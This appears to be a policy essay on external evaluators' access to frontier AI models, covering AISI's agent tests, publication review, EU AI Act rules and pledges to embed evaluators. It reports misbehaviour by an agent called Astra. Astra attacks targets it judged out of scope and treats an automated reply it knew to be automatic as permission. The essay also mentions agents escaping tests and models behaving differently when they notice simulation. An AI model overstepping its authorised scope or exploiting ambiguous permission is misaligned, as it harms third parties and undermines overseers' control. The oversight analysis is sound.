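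With access to the chain of thought, AISI could read Astra's reasoning as well as observe its attacks. Astra often considered whether a target was in scope, and sometimes attacked after deciding that it wasn't. AISI looked more closely at the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing. In 82% of runs of these scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action. The test software always replied with the same automated message, telling it to use its best judgement, and Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. In some cases, Astra had already identified the message as automated in its reasoning. Without access to that reasoning, a tester might have concluded that Astra had misunderstood the reply.

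When AISI added a line to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, runs with unsanctioned actions on outside targets fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. The remaining 8% is worrying in an agent that may run thousands of times, but most of the behaviour in these scenarios seems to have depended on ambiguity about what the test allowed.

Souly and colleagues consider simulation awareness the main limitation, since the model may behave differently if it notices that its surroundings are simulated. Astra sometimes identified real mistakes in the simulation, and a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may be more willing to attack. AISI thinks this may explain some of the behaviour but still finds the behaviour concerning. The results also don't measure how often customers would see such attacks, because OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of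 the activity.

OpenAI says its alignment tests show that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI found that Astra did considerably worse than its predecessor in scenarios designed around one type of failure from recent incidents. Both results may be right, because Astra could behave better on average and still do worse in those scenarios.

By late 2026, Anthropic, like OpenAI, had allowed third-party testing with access to the full chain of thought and no cyber classifiers. AISI used this access to study the July supply-chain attack for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), replacing the internet with a simulator.

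Testing models without safeguards can also show clearly what they are capable of. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built without planting a route for attackers to find. The goal was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the network and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. Without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

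The token budget also mattered. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. AISI's time-horizon estimates limit runs to 2.5 million tokens, about 1/29 of that number, so a test under that limit would have missed this success too.

AISI describes these results as a minimum, since better software, a larger budget or human help could improve them. But a mistake in the network's router let the models skip a stage, which made the challenge easier than AISI intended. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack, and some of its defences were off. The models' success is strong evidence that they can carry out long and inventive attacks, but much weaker evidence that they could succeed against a company with a well-staffed security team.

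### What outsiders still take on trust

Evaluators given a special version of a model can learn more about its dangerous abilities than those who buy access to the released model. But they have to trust the developer about what the special version is, whereas evaluators who buy access at least know that customers use the same product.

The most basic assumption is that the API serves the version the developer says it does. An evaluator without the weights can't inspect them to confirm that the model is the "final checkpoint", as described. If the API serves the wrong version, a mistake seems more likely than fraud. AISI, for example, received a misconfigured version of GPT-5.5.

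Evaluators who test a version without refusals also have to assume that the developer trained it to be as useful as possible, since a model can answer every request and still answer badly. Comparing that version with the ordinary one on harmless tasks may reveal a general loss of skill, but not a loss confined to dangerous subjects, because the ordinary version refuses those requests and leaves no score to compare.

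The tested version may also differ from the released one. The evaluator can compare them only after launch, by repeating some harmless tests on the public model. A large change in the scores would suggest that the versions differ. Similar scores would be only partly reassuring, because further training might have changed how the model behaves in situations the tests don't cover. The developer can also update the model later.

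The remaining assumption is that the developer's assurances are true and complete. Outsiders can sometimes disprove an assurance. If OpenAI says it has shared every technique that drastically improves a model's performance, an evaluator could disprove this by finding one that OpenAI was already using but hadn't shared. To confirm it, the evaluator would need to know everything OpenAI had tried. METR's interpretation of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour similarly depends on OpenAI having reported the incidents that mattered.

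A specific written assurance is better evidence than silence, because an employee or a later incident could expose it as false, but it is not independent evidence. If a conclusion depends on all four assumptions, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81% (0.95^4 ≈ 0.81). Real assumptions aren't independent, and a false one doesn't always make the conclusion wrong, but uncertainty of this size can remain even when evaluators run their own tests perfectly.

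### Who can approve publication

Deeper access often gives the developer more say over what the evaluator can publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 allow evaluators to use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but only after OpenAI reviews it and approves it in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

The confidentiality rule for outputs of unreleased models applies to any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released to the public by the proposed publication date. Read literally, this would cover a helpful-only version even after the ordinary model's launch, because the public never gets that version. Evaluators would then need OpenAI's approval to publish results that tests of the public model can't provide. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the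 model would be long out of date. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some evaluators decline, including METR, which has a policy of taking no payment. This removes one source of pressure on METR, but OpenAI still has the right to review what METR publishes.

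OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and it says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR's conclusions were also fairly favourable to OpenAI, so the review shows little about what would happen if an evaluator wanted to publish something alarming.

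The terms for the Frontier Risk Report gave METR more freedom. The four companies had no right to approve the public report, although they could redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. It mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

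Companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. A company that expected an embarrassing result would have had the most reason to leave, and readers might not have known it had taken part. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected this arrangement and some of its editorial decisions. It avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

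## What laws, codes and commitments require

Under a contract, an evaluator gets only the access the developer agrees to. A law can require more, but developers could comply with many of the rules on outside evaluation without letting anyone test a model that lacks safeguards. The rules differ in whether they cover such a model, who decides on access, and what happens if the developer refuses.

### The EU code of practice

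The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't follow it have to comply with the Act in another way, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

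Under the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to testing it themselves. Appendix 3.4 lists what evaluators should get:

- access to the model, including "as appropriate" its activations, gradients, chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards
- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results
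- enough time, for example at least 20 business days for most evaluations
- enough computing power and engineering help, including help to find refusals that lower the scores

The code's phrase "as appropriate" lets the developer make the first judgement about what a test requires. The code also calls for a helpful-only version only "if it exists", so a developer that has never trained one has none to provide. Another appendix partly closes this gap by requiring signatories to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could. Testing only with refusals on would therefore be hard to justify for a model with published weights, because misusers can remove its refusals. It would be easier to justify for a model that people can reach only through an API.

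A developer can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged acceptable. Its benchmark scores must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from negligible differences, and it must raise no new risks. A new flagship model is very unlikely to qualify. The second is when the developer searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but fails to appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, developers may use this exemption fairly often.

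The code's requirements are stricter for access after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. The words "as appropriate" don't limit this duty, although the "similarly safe" exemption applies. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's requirement that evaluators get written approval before publishing would conflict with that limit if it applied to these evaluators. But developers still set the criteria for choosing evaluators, and this access begins only after the model is released.

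Before releasing a model, each signatory must also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. It must describe the access that outside evaluators had, and compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers have fully drawn out its abilities. The AI Office should therefore see much of the comparison that Bowen and colleagues wanted companies to publish, even if the public doesn't.

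### Article 92 and its use so far

Under the code, developers choose their own evaluators. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The AI Office can do this when a developer's written information is insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to specify the access it wants and set a deadline. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for an API, source code, model weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and any access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators'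 activity, which would help keep test questions secret.

The access rules don't mention helpful-only models, but they probably cover one that already exists. Employees may have access to it, and developers must not impose technical constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation, which refusals can do in a capability test. It is less clear whether the Commission could make a developer train one. The Commission might not need to, because experts with the weights could remove the refusals, as Bowen and colleagues did with Llama.

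When the Commission appoints experts, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule protects the experts' independence, but it could make it harder to appoint organizations such as Apollo Research, whose experience comes largely from working with developers.

Refusal can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of an infringement.

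The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and has begun by requesting information. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August and calls such requests legally binding. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, dates them to 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves their legal force uncertain. The requests covered independent external evaluations, among other topics. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in November that the AI Office was still analysing the answers.

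Virkkunen also said that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents escaped from tests. The companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. The Commission also wanted information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). None of the steps it had made public by late November was an Article 92 evaluation. Several civil society groups urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

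Developers might challenge such an evaluation if it concerned an unreleased model. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that some experts therefore think the Act doesn't apply to the July incidents. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the Commission's strongest powers may not cover the internal models that worry Apollo Research most.

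### What counts as "appropriate" access

The code allows three standards for what is "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to make these standards concrete by proposing three access levels, each of which includes the access from the levels below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Matching standard |
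|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | API, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | System prompt, outline of training data, statements about internal tests, list of safeguards and how well they work | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Unfiltered fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling settings, classifier responses | Detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
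| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom training objective, the classifiers themselves | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates or models that pose little risk, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the results. They think developers could already provide AL2 without serious security risks. They believed no outsiders had yet tried white-box evaluation on a closed model.

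Even the lowest level includes a helpful-only model. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers should probably give evaluators the least safeguarded version before release, because they must do so after release anyway and the risks and costs are similar. The point about risk is persuasive, at least for evaluators with good security. The argument is weaker as a reading of the code, because only the duty before release depends on what is "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues accept that the code is open to interpretation, and their levels have no official status.

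They are also inconsistent about time. They describe evaluators at AL1 as having too little time to design their own tests, but elsewhere they treat 20 business days as enough to do so. In practice, evaluators have often had much less. A week of access to a helpful-only model, for example, would meet AL1 for the model but not for time. A developer that claims to provide "AL1 access" should therefore state what it gave on each of the three dimensions.

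Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Under AEF-1, an evaluator needs "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Depending on the test, this can include the system prompt, information about training, internal results and known vulnerabilities. The forum also recommends fine-tuning access when customers can fine-tune the model.

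Tying access to the purpose of the test makes sense because safeguard tests and capability tests need different versions of the model. But the developer and evaluator can disagree about what access is "sufficient", and AEF-1 gives the evaluator no legal right to more access. AEF-1 can help an evaluator justify turning down a poor offer of access, if the evaluator can afford to lose the work.

### British and American arrangements

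The UK's AISI depends on voluntary agreements for access to models. Before taking power in 2024, the Labour Party promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. AISI has already tested models with classifiers off and with full access to the chain of thought, so a statutory right of access would probably help mainly by making access certain. A developer could no longer withdraw access after an embarrassing result, and AISI could require access from companies that had never offered it.

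In the United States, CAISI's agreements with developers are also voluntary. They can lead to access to models without safeguards, as NIST reported in May 2026, but a developer that declines faces no direct legal penalty.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is mainly about disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer can be fined for failing to publish this information, but the law doesn't oblige it to hire an evaluator. Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with evaluators. As drafted, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct.

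A duty to be audited would go further, but it wouldn't in itself require developers to hand over a helpful-only model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits of whether developers complied with the bill. Auditors can do much of that with documents and interviews. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a company's security and decision-making as well as its models, and they propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues don't think this is feasible yet. An audit can find failures that no model test would detect, such as a company ignoring its own rules, without measuring the model's hidden abilities.

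In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes its call for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could meet this commitment by hiring an auditor who never tests a model. CNBC also reports that nobody had settled how to pay such evaluators, what access they would have or whom they would report to.

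| Rule | Access to a model without safeguards? | Who decides | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, before release | Yes, where appropriate and if one exists | The developer, under AI Office supervision | Possible fine under the AI Act |
| EU code, after release | Yes, if one exists and no exemption applies | The developer selects evaluators by published criteria | Possible fine under the AI Act |
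| Article 92 | Probably, if one exists; the Commission can also demand weights | The Commission | Fine or restrictions on sale |
| AEF-1 | If the test requires it | Evaluator and developer, by agreement | The evaluator can turn down the work |
| AISI and CAISI agreements | Sometimes | Both sides, by agreement | No direct legal penalty |
| California's SB 53 | No | The developer | No penalty for refusing access |
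| White House accord | No | The developer | No legal penalty |

### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work with a company's internal models, staff and documents over a long period, so they can examine much more than the final checkpoint.

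Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Testers with only API access can't tell, for example, whether a company's monitoring covers all its internal agents. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. Apollo warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

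The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, lists independence as a requirement, which makes Accenture an awkward choice.

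The same update describes a more convincing step. Anthropic had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio was also working as an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. Employee-like access may well include models without safeguards, but the phrase doesn't guarantee it, because employees don't all have the same permissions.

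OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak to third parties. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed his account. Embedded evaluators depend on employees feeling free to talk to them, so fear of dismissal could make the evaluators' access much less useful.

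On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of its embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements gave less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its much weaker commitments under the White House accord. By December 2026, both companies had begun embedding evaluators, but Anthropic had come closer to its original pledge, at least with METR.

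The pledges may eventually influence European law. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, the AI Office asked experts what access embedded evaluators should have, when a developer may redact their findings, and whether reports should disclose what access the developer refused. The office planned a workshop for January 2027. Because the code refers to the state of the art, regulators could come to expect other developers to do what one developer now does voluntarily.

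### Whether access should be mandatory

The main argument for compulsory access is that voluntary access fails where outsiders need it most. A company can refuse because it has something to hide or just doesn't want to delay a launch. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies that grant access can still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of evaluators' work. A company can also decide by itself to withdraw access, as Anthropic did, for a good safety reason, when it halted external cyber evaluations in August 2026.

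Three objections to a legal right of access are good reasons to write the law carefully and pay for expert evaluators, but they don't show that companies should be free to refuse access. First, a right to access doesn't create the expertise to use it. A regulator with the weights of a frontier model and no skilled testers might learn less than METR does through an API. Second, developers may do only what the law requires, and Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, worry that it could become a "checkbox exercise". Third, the words "if it exists" could discourage a developer from making a helpful-only model, since the developer would then have to share it.

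The main argument for voluntary access is that it has already worked. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access. AISI had already tested the model, though it had no legal power to demand access. Companies may also explain more to evaluators they trust than to a regulator that can fine them. A law that listed specific types of access could soon be out of date, or could expose models to theft if a regulator's security were poor.

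But the Commission couldn't yet enforce the AI Act in May, so both bodies in the Mythos episode depended on goodwill, and one had far more experience of testing. The episode is better evidence for building a skilled institute than for keeping access voluntary. The Decoder took it as a sign of how much European regulators depended on companies volunteering access. Trust is a stronger argument for voluntary access, since much of METR's most useful information came from conversations and private documents that might be hard to specify in a law. But companies could still volunteer more than a legal minimum required.

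The most useful legal minimum would probably be a narrow rule for models above a certain level of ability. It could require the developer either to make a version without refusals or to let a qualified evaluator fine-tune one on the developer's servers, and to allow at least four weeks for testing. The EU comes closest to this, but the code doesn't require developers to create the version evaluators need, and the Commission has yet to show publicly how it would use Article 92 to get one.
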